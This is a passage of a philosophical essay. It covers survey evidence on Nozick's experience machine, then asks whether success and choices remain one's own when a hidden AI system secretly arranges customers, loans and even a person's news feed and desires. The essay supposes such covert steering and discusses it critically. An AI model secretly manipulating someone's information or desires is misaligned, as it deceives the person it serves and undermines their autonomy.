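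Nozick predicted that people would refuse to plug in, but he didn't survey anyone. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version and found that 71% did. Most people surveyed therefore answered as Nozick predicted.

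Nozick may have been wrong about why people refuse the machine. Weijers also asked for reasons, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused gave one that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might go wrong. Another 9% gave reasons a hedonist could give, such as that coming out every two years would be depressing. Some mentioned responsibilities to other people, though they were told to ignore these and the question is about their own good. Weijers attributed another 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, including those of people who called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia objects that it seems unfair to discount "unnatural" as a mistake, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

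Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people much with this thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, Löhr (2018) found that 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople failed to imagine the case as written. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the machine.

### Status quo bias

The rival explanation that has most weakened step 5 is status quo bias, an irrational preference for the present state of things. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with experiments in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% swapped when offered the chance to do so at no cost, though random assignment should have left far more of them with the reward they liked less. In a field study of electricity customers, one group had a reliable but expensive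 supply and the other had a cheaper but less reliable one. About 60% of each group preferred the supply they already had, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

Answers to Nozick's question are open to the same bias, since it asks you to give up the life you have for one you don't know. You might refuse because you care about reality, or because you don't like giving up what is yours. The original story can't show which explanation is right, because refusing the machine preserves both reality and the status quo.

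Bostrom and Ord proposed a general remedy in 2006, the reversal test, which makes the other option the status quo. Kolber had already suggested this for the experience machine in 1994, by telling people that they have been in the machine all along and asking whether they want to leave. They should leave if they value reality and stay in the machine if they dislike change.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this on three groups of 24 students. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. One group was told nothing about life outside the program, and 54% wanted to leave. Another group was told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 13% wanted to leave. The last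 group was told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and only half wanted to leave.

De Brigard concluded that people are averse to abandoning the life they have known, whether real or virtual, and that their reaction to Nozick's machine is therefore not evidence that they value contact with reality. His results don't fully support this. If attachment to the status quo were the only influence, nearly everyone should have stayed in the machine. But about half of the students who knew nothing about life outside chose to leave, even though they had no promise that it would be more pleasant and the bias favored staying. They had some other reason to leave, even if it was partly curiosity.

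The prison case is weak evidence against Nozick for a different reason, since he excluded dire alternatives. It is also the result that tends to get quoted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the 13% as if it were De Brigard's overall finding, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was. The groups were also small. With 24 students, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure between about 35% and 72%. De Brigard never tested Nozick's own version on his students, so, as Weijers acknowledges, any comparison with the 84% mixes different samples and conditions.

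In the Monaco case, half of the students turned down a life that was both real and enviable, and it isn't obvious that pleasure or contact with reality can explain why.

### The people you would leave behind

Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that some of the apparent bias may be reluctance to lose one's family and friends. Someone who leaves the machine for Monaco loses everyone they know. In Nozick's version, it is much less clear that someone who plugs in loses their relationships, because Nozick doesn't say whether they would go on seeming to have them. So the reversed story changes more than just the status quo.

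Smith also ran his own surveys, in two countries and with a much wider range of people. When leaving the machine meant starting life anew, 71% preferred to stay. In the most similar of De Brigard's scenarios, where the man at the door stresses that life outside is nothing like the life you know, 59% preferred to stay. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may make status quo bias look stronger than it is in De Brigard's results, but he thinks a noticeable amount of bias would remain.

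Smith also objected, more broadly, that nobody filling in a questionnaire can adopt the state of mind of a person who really faces this decision. That is true, but it may not be a serious problem, because the question is which life is better, and people may judge that more clearly when they aren't terrified.

Weijers later tested the relationship hypothesis directly. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), a set of conference slides, not a peer-reviewed paper, he reports asking 140 American adults, recruited online, about a machine that serves only one person and offers enhanced versions of that person's favourite people, but nobody real. About 42% said they should accept a place. He asked another 101 people to suppose also that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of contact whether or not they joined one themselves. In this group, 68%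 said they should accept. Weijers infers that reality is worth roughly half as much to people once they have lost their existing relationships.

This may help hedonism less than it appears to. The simulated relatives are available in both versions, and they are better company than the real ones. If people cared only about how time with their families felt, the enhanced copies should have been just as attractive when the real people were still around. The copies were more attractive when the real people were gone, as we would expect if respondents wanted their actual husbands and sisters. That is a wish for contact with a particular part of reality, not with reality in general. Even when their real relatives were gone, 32% chose to stay out of the machine.

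In his 2013 paper, Weijers also considered people who prefer to stay in the machine because of their relationships there. He wrote that if this preference is rational, it is great news for hedonists, because it shows that we may reasonably prefer the life we experience to a real one. But the preference may not support hedonism, since a student who turns down a real life in Monaco to go home to a simulated family may be giving up a lot of pleasure.

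### Boris

The reversed cases can't be neutral, because they make the machine the status quo instead of removing the status quo altogether. In his 2014 paper, Weijers tried to remove it. Boris, a stranger, learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his worst ones in reality. He must now live the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers tells readers to assume that the machine always works and to ignore the effects on anyone else, then asks what the best thing is for Boris to do for himself.

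About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version. The 2018 slides attribute 16 points of this roughly 40-percentage-point shift to cleaning up the story and removing distractions, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between reality and the machine. So the even split, which targets status quo bias most directly, explains less than a third of the shift, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism and similar theories.

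Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris's options are still unequal, because the machine is much more fun. You could think that reality matters in itself and still think Boris should take the machine, because pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results fit this view rather well. The students were much keener to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, as people would be if they gave weight to both pleasure and reality.

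Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that both lives would be equally happy and equally long, and put it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 (90%) said Boris should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes two objections to this. One is that the survey didn't let people answer "the lives are equally good", which is the hedonist's answer. Cosker-Rowland had anticipated this, arguing that hedonists forced to choose should pick each life about equally often. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality mattered in itself.

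The better objection is that if you give up nothing by choosing reality, you should choose it even if you think there is only a slight chance that it matters. The encyclopedia calls this the freebie problem. It also affects one of Smith's surveys, in which people who left the machine would find their old lives recreated outside. Nozick's original question avoided it by making people give up bliss to stay in reality. Cosker-Rowland's result can't show how much reality matters, or even that all 73 were confident that it matters at all.

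But the equal comparison is the right one for a question like Ana's, because a small loss would still be a loss. For the same reason, it was wrong to compare her profit with bankruptcy.

### Pills and shared worlds

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, which is more familiar. Only 29% of their participants would plug into the machine, but 53% would take an experience pill, which improves how they feel, and 89% would take a pill that improves their overall functioning.

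This might mean that many objections to the machine are about tanks and electrodes, but the pills also differ from the machine in leaving people in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the experience pill doesn't affect how its users perceive their surroundings, so the choice is between pleasure and having feelings that suit one's situation. Someone who takes the functioning pill still does things, and presumably does them better. That is consistent with Nozick's view that we want to live our own lives, but a pill and a machine differ in too many ways for the comparison to be much of a test of that view.

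Inglis (2021) instead described a worse machine, which supplies constant pleasure but no simulated world, and imagined a future in which every sentient being is in one. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and 5.3% said yes. This result is hard to use against hedonism about well-being, because a question about everyone's future prompts moral judgements as well as judgements about what is good for a person. Some participants may also have found the prospect boring or disgusting.

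De Brigard (2025) restates his case in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, fifteen years after the original experiment. He now attributes the refusals to risk aversion as well as status quo bias, and points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where people find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. Risk aversion is a plausible explanation, given how many students worried about breakdowns. But Second Life is a poor stand-in for the experience machine, because its users know they are in a virtual environment and meet real people there. Nozick considered a similar case, a tank in which everyone shares a coordinated illusion, and thought it might be less objectionable than a private illusion but still objectionable.

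### What is left of the argument

*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson 2018) describes how hedonists have used results like these to claim that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism, and that Nozick's argument therefore fails. If the argument was meant to be decisive, they are right, because the majority against the machine disappears when people are asked about a stranger with a mixed past. Anyone who still cites the machine as if it settled the matter is relying on the version of the thought experiment most exposed to bias.

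It doesn't follow that contact with reality has no value. Showing that people refuse the machine partly out of bias weakens the evidence for that value but isn't evidence against it. Some evidence also remains, such as the students who left the machine for an unknown life and the adults who turned down perfected copies of their relatives. Weijers himself allows that there may be better arguments against hedonism than the machine, such as Shelly Kagan's case of a businessman whose family and colleagues secretly deceive him. That case doesn't seem to involve status quo bias. I think most people give reality some weight but will trade it for enough pleasure.

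None of this is much evidence about authorship, because the machine removes authorship together with nearly everything else. Boris has no real friends, work or decisions in the machine, so people who choose reality for him could be choosing it for any of these. The closest thing to a separate test of authorship is a change of wording between two versions of the survey. In a 2011 version, Weijers told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 out of 124 (about 60%) chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, he told students that it only *felt* that way and that "you didn't really do these things", and about 55% chose the machine. The students came from different classes in different years, and a gap that size could easily be chance. Still, if people wanted reality mostly for its real decisions, removing them should have made a bigger difference.

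A proper test would compare two lives Boris could lead outside the tank. In one, he builds up a business himself. In the other, he works just as hard and has the same customers and friends, but without his knowledge something else ensures that the business succeeds. He is equally happy in both. Contact with real people and things can't be someone's reason for preferring the first life for him, since he has that contact in both.

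## Is a success still yours if an AI secretly arranged it?

Boris works equally hard and is equally happy in both lives, so anyone who would rather he had the life without the secret guarantee must think the guarantee makes his success less his own. Philosophers who write about achievement mostly agree that wanting something, working for it and getting it are not enough to make the success your own, but they disagree about what else is needed.

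### Difficulty and competence

Gwen Bradford has developed the most detailed account of achievement. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. In *Failure*, she gives examples where the difficulty or the competence is missing. A passenger who takes a helicopter to the top of Everest has achieved nothing, because the trip wasn't difficult for her. Charlie, who has never played golf, takes a wild swing while facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it into the hole. However hard he tried, he didn't achieve a hole-in-one, because he didn't competently cause it.

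An achievement doesn't have to produce anything good. Running a marathon is an achievement, but it leaves nothing behind. One could reply that the running is itself a valuable product. According to *the intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), a blog post about Bradford's work, she then asks why the running is valuable. The most plausible answer, and her own view, is that it is hard and the runner overcomes the difficulty. She thinks exercising our basic capacities is good for us, and that an achievement exercises two of them together, the will and reason.

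Ana's three years were certainly difficult, but the AI system raises doubts about her competence. Bradford takes competence to require some understanding of what you are doing, and Ana's understanding was partly wrong. She thought the reading group was attracting new people, when often the system's suggestions were bringing them in. So on Bradford's account, secrecy can reduce an achievement even if it wrongs nobody. If Ana had known about the system, she could have taken it into account in her plans, and the same amount of help might have left her with a greater achievement.

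The loss may not be large. Bradford accepts that achievements often involve much luck, and no shopkeeper knows exactly why customers come in. Ana was right about her stock and her accounts but wrong about one important cause among many.

Bradford's account of failure also bears on Ana's case. Many of our aims are contrastive, meaning we aim to do one thing *rather than* another. Georgia, a recreational runner, wants to finish a marathon at least as fast as last year rather than slower. If she comes 564th and beats her old time, she succeeds, whereas an elite runner who finishes 564th fails. If a tornado stops the race just after the start, neither of them succeeds or fails. On this view, failing is bad in itself and worse than merely not succeeding.

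Desire theories already implied that if Ana wanted to rescue the shop herself, she didn't get what she wanted. If she aimed to save it herself rather than have somebody rescue it, Bradford's account has the worse implication that she failed, because she got the very thing she was trying to avoid. Her three years might still have been an achievement, since Bradford thinks a difficult and competent process can be one even if it misses its goal. In her partly fictional example, Alexander Graham Bell fails to make a hearing aid for his wife and mother and invents the telephone.

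### The archer and the wind

Ernest Sosa developed a related idea to explain what knowledge is. In his example, an archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shot skilfully, and apt if it hits *because* she shot skilfully. Suppose a gust blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the archer's skill doesn't explain why it hit.

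A secret helper could act like the second gust, but could also help an archer in other ways. One helper puts a magnet behind the target, so that every arrow hits, however badly she shoots. Another puts up a windbreak, so that good shots hit and bad shots miss. In both cases, the archer may not know about the help, and she may be unable to hit anything that day without it. But whether she hits the target depends on her skill only when the helper uses the windbreak.

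Much of the help Ana got was like the windbreak, in that her success still depended on her own work. The system prompted the critic to visit, but he liked her shop and would presumably have disliked a bad one. It sent her customers, but those who came back did so because of the books. The loan gave her time, which she could have wasted. If the system had sent enough buyers to keep *any* shop open, its help would have been like a magnet, and Ana's competence would explain very little of her success.

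Some philosophers instead say that you reach a goal competently only if your own actions made success likely. This test is harder to apply to Ana. With the system in place, her work made success likely, but without the system the shop would have closed whatever she did. The answer depends on whether we treat the system as part of her circumstances or as a rival cause of the result.

### The achievement gap

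Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go, retired in November 2019. He had lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo three years earlier, and he told reporters that he could no longer be at the top even if he became number one. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use his retirement to introduce what they call the achievement gap, a loss of opportunities for achievement as machines take over people's work.

They judge achievements by weighing four conditions together. The output should be good, or at least not bad. The agent should make a significant contribution that isn't just luck. A lottery winner wouldn't be rich if she hadn't bought the ticket, but she didn't achieve her wealth. The agent should also have put in effort or time, or endured stress. Finally, the agent should have acted voluntarily, although someone who finishes a marathon at gunpoint has still done something impressive.

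| Condition | What automation does to it | What the hidden system did to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable output | Moves many people into supporting tasks with less valuable outputs | Nothing, since the shop is as good as she thought |
| Significant contribution, not luck | Shifts the causal work to the machine | Did part of the causal work |
| Cost to the agent | Usually lowers it | Little, since she still worked for three years |
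| Voluntary action | Little, in most cases | Little, unless it also steered what she wanted |

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation undermines the first three conditions, but they rely little on the fourth, because an achievement can be involuntary, such as a marathon run at gunpoint. They compare people who maintain machines to a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. Even AlphaGo's designers weren't responsible for its particular moves, which surprised them.

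The claim about cost is less convincing. Software finds an Uber driver's passengers and plans the route, but the driver may have to work longer hours for a decent wage. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra hardship doesn't make an achievement greater if it is arbitrary or goes into less valuable work. They are right, but their argument then relies mainly on the other two conditions.

Ana's case differs from ordinary automation, which people can usually see. A warehouse worker who follows a route on a screen knows he didn't plan it. Ana had a valuable result after three hard years, so she had good reason to think the achievement was hers. Of the four conditions, only her causal contribution was in doubt, and that is the hardest one for her to check.

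Daniel Tigard accepts that automation threatens achievement but denies that it creates an "achievement gap". The term is modelled on "responsibility gap", a situation in which a machine does harm and blame seems fitting, but there is nobody it would be fitting to blame. An achievement gap would require that praise seems fitting and that there is nobody to praise, and Tigard argues that these can't both be true. If a long-lost friend sends you a birthday greeting, you may want to praise her for remembering. When you learn that her calendar sent it automatically, you realize that praise was never fitting, so you don't look for someone else to praise.

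Tigard is probably right about the word. If the booksellers' jury took back Ana's prize, nobody would think it was still owed to someone. But he also argues that workers can't really be harmed in this way, because once we identify them we see that they don't deserve the praise. That doesn't follow. A sprinter who is tripped at the start of a race doesn't deserve the medal, but she has still lost her chance to win it.

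Lucas Scripter distinguishes a weak thesis, that automation will open some achievement gaps, from a strong one, that it will leave people with fewer achievements overall. Lee's retirement supports the weak thesis. The strong thesis is much harder to establish, since people who lose one opportunity may find others in sport, art or family life, as Danaher and Nyholm themselves suggest. Hidden help makes it even harder to establish, because people would still report achievements that were partly someone else's work, and a survey would not detect the loss.

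### The extra $250

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, illustrated the problem with a numerical example in his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. An AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone. It gives you $250 so that you will have at least $1,000,000. You then earn the $999,750 you would have earned anyway. How much of the million did you make?

A bookkeeper would say that you made 99.975% of the million dollars and the AI made 0.025%. A sceptic would say that you had no influence on the total, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the full million.

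The bookkeeper and the sceptic disagree about counterfactual dependence, that is, whether the outcome would have been different if you had acted differently. The bookkeeper treats the *gift* as fixed. The AI has handed over $250 and left, so if you stop working now, you will have only $250. The sceptic instead treats the AI's *policy* as fixed, so the gift varies with the forecast.

Yudkowsky connects the sceptic's reasoning with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a smaller sum beside it. An extremely reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it foresaw that you would take the box alone. People who leave the smaller sum treat the predictor's past action as depending on what they decide now. The sceptic treats the AI's gift the same way.

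Now suppose a different AI gives everyone $1,000,000 and leaves them to earn whatever they can. You earn $999,750 and end up with $1,999,750. This AI has given you four thousand times as much as the other one did, yet the sceptic thinks it has interfered less, because every dollar you earned added to your total.

If you earn *w*, the first AI leaves you with *w* or $1,000,000, whichever is larger, while the second leaves you with *w* + $1,000,000. Until you earn $1,000,000, each extra dollar you earn adds nothing to your total under the first policy and a full dollar under the second. The first works like a benefit that the state withdraws dollar for dollar as you earn, and the second like an unconditional income. One reader of the essay made a similar comparison, saying he would rather have fixed rules about who gets help than an official trying to improve him case by case.

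The table adds two more cases, a state that guarantees everyone at least $20,000 and a life with no help at all.

| Arrangement | Your total | Share you earned | Total if you had done nothing | Difference your work made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.975% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gift of $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | About 50% | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Floor of $20,000 | $999,750 | 100% | $20,000 | $979,750 |
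| No help | $999,750 | 100% | $0 | $999,750 |

The sceptic slightly overstates the case. The AI was making sure you had *at least* a million, so if you had been going to earn $1,200,000 yourself, it would have added nothing. You could therefore have raised the total by doing much better than you did, though doing worse wouldn't have lowered it below a million.

The sceptic's view also depends on how we describe the outcome. Another reader pointed out that if you pursue wealth, you earn a fortune and the AI gives you a pittance, whereas if you don't, the AI gives you the fortune and you live in idleness. You end up with the same amount of money but live a different life. If the system would have compensated for Ana's mistakes, her work may have made little difference to whether the shop survived, but she wouldn't have learned to keep accounts without it.

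### The helper's algorithm

Yudkowsky raises a good objection to the sceptic. Suppose the second AI gave you $1,000,000 because it had calculated that this would leave you with exactly $1,999,750, and it would have adjusted the gift to reach that total whatever you earned. You receive the same gift and do the same work, and nobody looking at your life could tell the two AIs apart. Yet the sceptic has to say that you no longer steered the outcome, so the value of your success would depend on the exact algorithm a helper used to decide.

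He replies that we care only about results in some cases but not in others. If you were trying to cure cancer, you wouldn't mind whether you or an AI found the cure. But if you want to make your own way in life, how you succeed is part of what you want. He also notes that an AI with a different algorithm probably wouldn't have given you exactly $250.

One reader offered a better reply, that the value depends on what the AI *would have done* if you had worked more or less, rather than on the algorithm as such. You still can't see that, but we often care about such things. For example, if a friend visits you every week but would stop if you lost your money, her visits are worth less to you than they seem, even if you stay rich and never find out.

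A more serious problem for the sceptic is that people can achieve things that would have happened without them. If a goalkeeper saves a shot that a defender on the line behind her would have cleared, the score is the same as it would have been without her, but she still made the save, and nobody would credit the defender. The lottery winner's wealth, by contrast, depended on her buying a ticket, but it was not an achievement. So counterfactual dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for achievement.

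The sceptic has noticed a real loss, but it is mainly a loss of control rather than of achievement. The goalkeeper made the save, but it didn't change the result. Likewise, in the $250 case, you earned nearly all the money, but earning it didn't change how much you had. Someone who wants to be good at making money has lost almost nothing, while someone who wants to control what happens to them has lost a great deal, at least if they care about their bank balance.

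### Safety nets and parents

The sceptic doesn't have to claim that every backup takes away your control, which would mean that nobody in a country with unemployment benefit is in charge of their own life. A safety net follows the same rule as the top-up AI, since you get whichever is larger, your earnings or the guaranteed minimum, but its minimum is usually far below what most people earn. If the minimum were $20,000, you would lose $979,750 by doing nothing. The top-up AI is troubling because it sets the minimum just above the most you were going to earn.

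Parents fall in between. A mother who would pay her son's rent in an emergency leaves nearly everything up to him. If she would quietly replace every lost job and failed business with something just as good, she would be like the top-up AI. Yudkowsky thinks few human helpers could do this, because they can't forecast well enough to keep the outcome from depending partly on the person they are helping. An AI far more intelligent than the people it helped might be able to leave nothing up to them.

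Yudkowsky distinguishes two dangers in strong help. It may break the link between your choices and what happens to you, or you may rely on it so much that you stop trying, as some children with large trust funds do. Secrecy protects against the second danger. Ana worked hard partly because she thought nobody would rescue her if she failed, so in that respect hidden help was better for her than an open promise would have been. But secrecy doesn't prevent the first danger. Yudkowsky considers lying to people about how reliable the help is, but rejects it because we can want to steer our own lives, not just believe that we do.

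So Ana should ask what the system would have done if she had been lazier. If it sent the shop forty readers a week regardless, it was like the flat gift, and the rest of her success depended on her. If it sent more readers whenever her sales fell, it was closer to the top-up. The shop's records might look the same in both cases. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful helper should improve the stable rules of the world instead of adjusting individual lives.

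### A machine that nobody uses

Economists have recently begun to model what people lose when their work no longer makes a difference. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, assumes that besides pay, workers value producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. When a machine could do the same task, a nurse's careful work still helps the patient as much as before. But if the machine would otherwise have done the task, her work makes less difference, even if the hospital never switches the machine on.

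An example with invented figures shows how this could cost people their jobs:

1. A worker produces $100 of output a day. She would accept $60, because she finds the work meaningful. A machine could produce the same output for $70, so the firm employs her.
2. The machine's existence makes the work less meaningful to her, and she now needs $75 to take the job.
3. The machine costs $70, so the firm replaces her. It would not have done so if the machine hadn't first made her job less attractive.
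4. Before the invention, the work created $40 of value a day, the $100 of output minus the $60 it took to make the job worth her while. Now it creates $30.

In the third step, the machine takes the worker's job without getting cheaper or better. If an old contract fixes her wage, she may keep the job and bear the loss herself. Gans adds that a developer may profit from demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, because the demonstration lowers the value of the human alternative. Improving the machine's quality raises output, but making it more conspicuous only lowers the value of human work, so an invention can be profitable even if it makes society worse off.

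This is a theoretical model, so it can't be used to measure how much workers actually mind being replaceable. The nurse loses being needed, rather than achievement in Bradford's sense, because her work is as difficult and competent as before, like the save with a defender on the line. Her loss seems close to what Lee Sedol complained about, since AlphaGo didn't stop him from winning tournaments against people.

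One version of Gans's abstract describes workers as valuing "knowing that the output depends on their own contribution". If nobody knew that a machine had made that contribution unnecessary, workers would still feel that they made a difference, and there would be no reason for wages to change. But their belief that the output depended on them would be false. Hedonists and their critics already disagree about whether the workers would lose anything before they found out.

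### How much of it was yours?

If help can be partial, authorship presumably comes in degrees. A novelist has still written her book if her editor fixes the punctuation, but she has written less of it if the editor writes half the chapters. The obvious ways to calculate a person's share of the authorship give wrong answers.

The bookkeeper's method works only when contributions add up, as dollars do. Ana's shop needed both her work and the system's, so none of the profits came from her alone. Crediting each for the difference they made doesn't work either. The shop would have closed if either had been missing, so each would get 100% of the credit. If either alone had been enough, neither would get any.

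The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result. With two contributors, each one's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. In the $250 case, your work adds $999,750 if it comes first and nothing if the AI's guarantee is already in place, so your share is $499,875. With the flat gift, your work adds $999,750 either way. By this measure, you get credit for twice as much with the larger gift, which fits the sceptic's view, but with the small one you get credit for about half of the million instead of nothing.

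Ana's Shapley value is exactly half, because neither she nor the system could save the shop alone. But if we also count the bank and the landlord, since the shop couldn't have survived without them, her share drops to a quarter, though she did just as much. The calculation measures only how necessary each party was, and leaves out who struggled, who understood what was going on and who was trying to save a bookshop.

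People's judgements don't follow any of these rules. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI and a human make money by hacking bank accounts, with one giving the instruction and the other carrying it out. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause, and more to blame, in both roles. Credit may work differently. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that people who use generative AI take full responsibility for the result but have to share the credit with the system. Together, these papers suggest that people would have blamed Ana if her shop had failed, but would give her only part of the credit for its success. They are only a rough guide to her case, because the hacking experiment concerned a crime and neither example involves hidden help.

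*What Makes Creation Human?* proposes that an author is someone who can defend a work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. This test suits Ana's case better than a percentage does, because we can apply it to each part of her success. It suggests that her stock and opening hours are hers in a way that the crowd during her worst winter is not. She can explain why she opened on Sundays, and she could defend her choice of stock to a sceptical customer. But she can't explain why so many strangers came in that winter, and if she had tried, she would have given the wrong reason.

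## Does hidden direction make a choice less your own?

Ana can explain why she opened on Sundays, but the AI system might have influenced that decision too. So far it has steered her customers, a lender and a critic. If it also steered Ana, her reasons could be good and still not be entirely her own.

### Three ways to steer Ana

Suppose the system was working to get the shop open on Sundays. It could have changed Ana's circumstances by sending so many people to the café next door that the café began to open on Sundays. Ana would have seen the busy street and done the same. It could have changed her information by filling her news feed with true stories about bookshops that did well on Sundays and leaving out stories about shops that gave up after a month. Or it could have changed her desires by recommending films, over a winter, chosen to make her long for company, until she preferred working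 in the shop on Sundays to staying at home.

If the system changes the street, Ana is still right about everything that matters to her decision, because the crowd is real no matter who attracted it. If it selects her news, she draws a sensible conclusion from a biased sample, and she might have stayed closed if she had seen a fair one. If it changes her desires, the case is stranger, because she may have no false or one-sided beliefs about Sunday trading, and she reasons well, but from a wish that something else gave her.

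These methods overlap in practice, since a crowd also provides information and a news story can change what you want. But Ana could correct for the rigged news by reading the stories she missed, whereas reading more about Sunday trading wouldn't help her work out whether her longing for company is her own.

### Endorsement and history

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom is about whether you can act, and autonomy is about whether the desires that move you are your own. Nothing stopped Ana from staying closed, so any complaint about the planted desire must concern her autonomy. *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (Enoch, 2022) assumes that, other things being equal, a life is better for being shaped by the person's own values and choices, and says that a great many people share this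 assumption. If that is right, planting the desire could make Ana's life worse even if she enjoys her Sundays.

Harry Frankfurt argues that a desire is your own if you endorse it. Imagine two people with the same irresistible craving for a drug. One hates being moved by the craving, while the other is content with it. On Frankfurt's account, only the contented addict acts on a desire that is his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that on a strict account of this kind, it is irrelevant where a person's attitudes came from. So if Ana likes being someone who enjoys company on a Sunday, the desire is hers, even though the system planted it.

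But anyone able to plant a desire can presumably plant the approval as well. We could require Ana to approve of her approval, but then someone could have planted that too, and so on without end. Frankfurt later said that it is enough to be satisfied with one's motives, meaning that one feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. This stops the regress, but it doesn't help much against a skilful manipulator, who would make sure that Ana felt no resistance.

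Gerald Dworkin also thought that autonomy involves reflecting on one's desires and accepting or changing them, but he required the reflection itself to be free of manipulation. On his view, Ana's approval makes the desire hers even if the system gave it to her, but not if the system also manipulated her judgement.

That condition is already partly about history, and John Christman and Alfred Mele make history central. Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is yours if you didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if you had been paying attention. Suppose Ana could have seen how the system chose each film over the winter, and why. On this view, her desire is her own if she would have shrugged and carried on watching, but not if she would have cancelled her subscription, however much she enjoys her Sundays now. Her reaction counts only if she was able to think about the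 matter. Christman repeats in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2020) that endorsing a value under conditions that prevent reflection altogether doesn't make it authentic.

I think this is the right sort of test, but it can confuse resenting how a wish came about with disowning the wish itself. You might be furious to learn that your friends had schemed for months to get you and your husband together, yet have no doubt that your love for him is your own. Ana could likewise resent the scheming and still regard the wish as hers.

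Mele's best-known argument for taking history seriously compares two killers, whom De Marco and Cyr describe in their survey of the field, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Chuck had qualms about cruelty when he was young and deliberately trained himself out of them. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when a team of psychologists erased her values in her sleep and replaced them with Chuck's. Both now kill someone and fully endorse what they do. Most people who hear the story blame Chuck and not Sally, and the only relevant difference seems to be how they came to have their values.

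In the reversed version, the psychologists give Chuck Sally's values, and he spends the next day doing charitable things that would once have been unthinkable to him. This is closer to Ana's case because the result is good. Many people would give Chuck no credit, although some philosophers think he deserves praise. An AI that secretly made people kinder would raise the same disagreement.

Historical accounts also face a difficulty, because every desire has a history and we choose very little of it. A child whose parents read to her every night didn't decide to love books. People who become parents or find religion may also change profoundly in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. If those desires can be our own, an unchosen origin isn't enough to disqualify Ana's. One plausible difference is whether the influence leaves you able to question the desires it gave you. On that view, someone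 whose education removed this ability would be governed by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her "programmers".

So it matters what Ana does with her desire after she gets it. If she would cut back her Sundays when an old friend complained of never seeing her, then she is weighing the desire against the other things she cares about, as she does with most of the desires she grew up with. If she learns about the films, thinks it over for a few months and still wants to open on Sundays, I find it hard to see what more she could do to make the desire her own. But she hadn't done this when she first opened on a Sunday, so I don't think her later approval can settle whose decision that was.

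### The controller who did nothing

The system could raise doubts about whether Ana's choices were her own even if it never interfered with her. Suppose she spent a week deciding whether to renew the lease while the system monitored her, set to intervene if she was about to give up the shop. She renewed, so it never intervened.

Frankfurt invented this kind of case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), though he mentions that Nozick had already used a similar one in lectures. He was arguing against the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. He begins with Jones, who has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and obeys, he isn't responsible for what he does. But if he acts for his original reasons, the threat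 doesn't reduce his responsibility, even though he would otherwise have given in to it.

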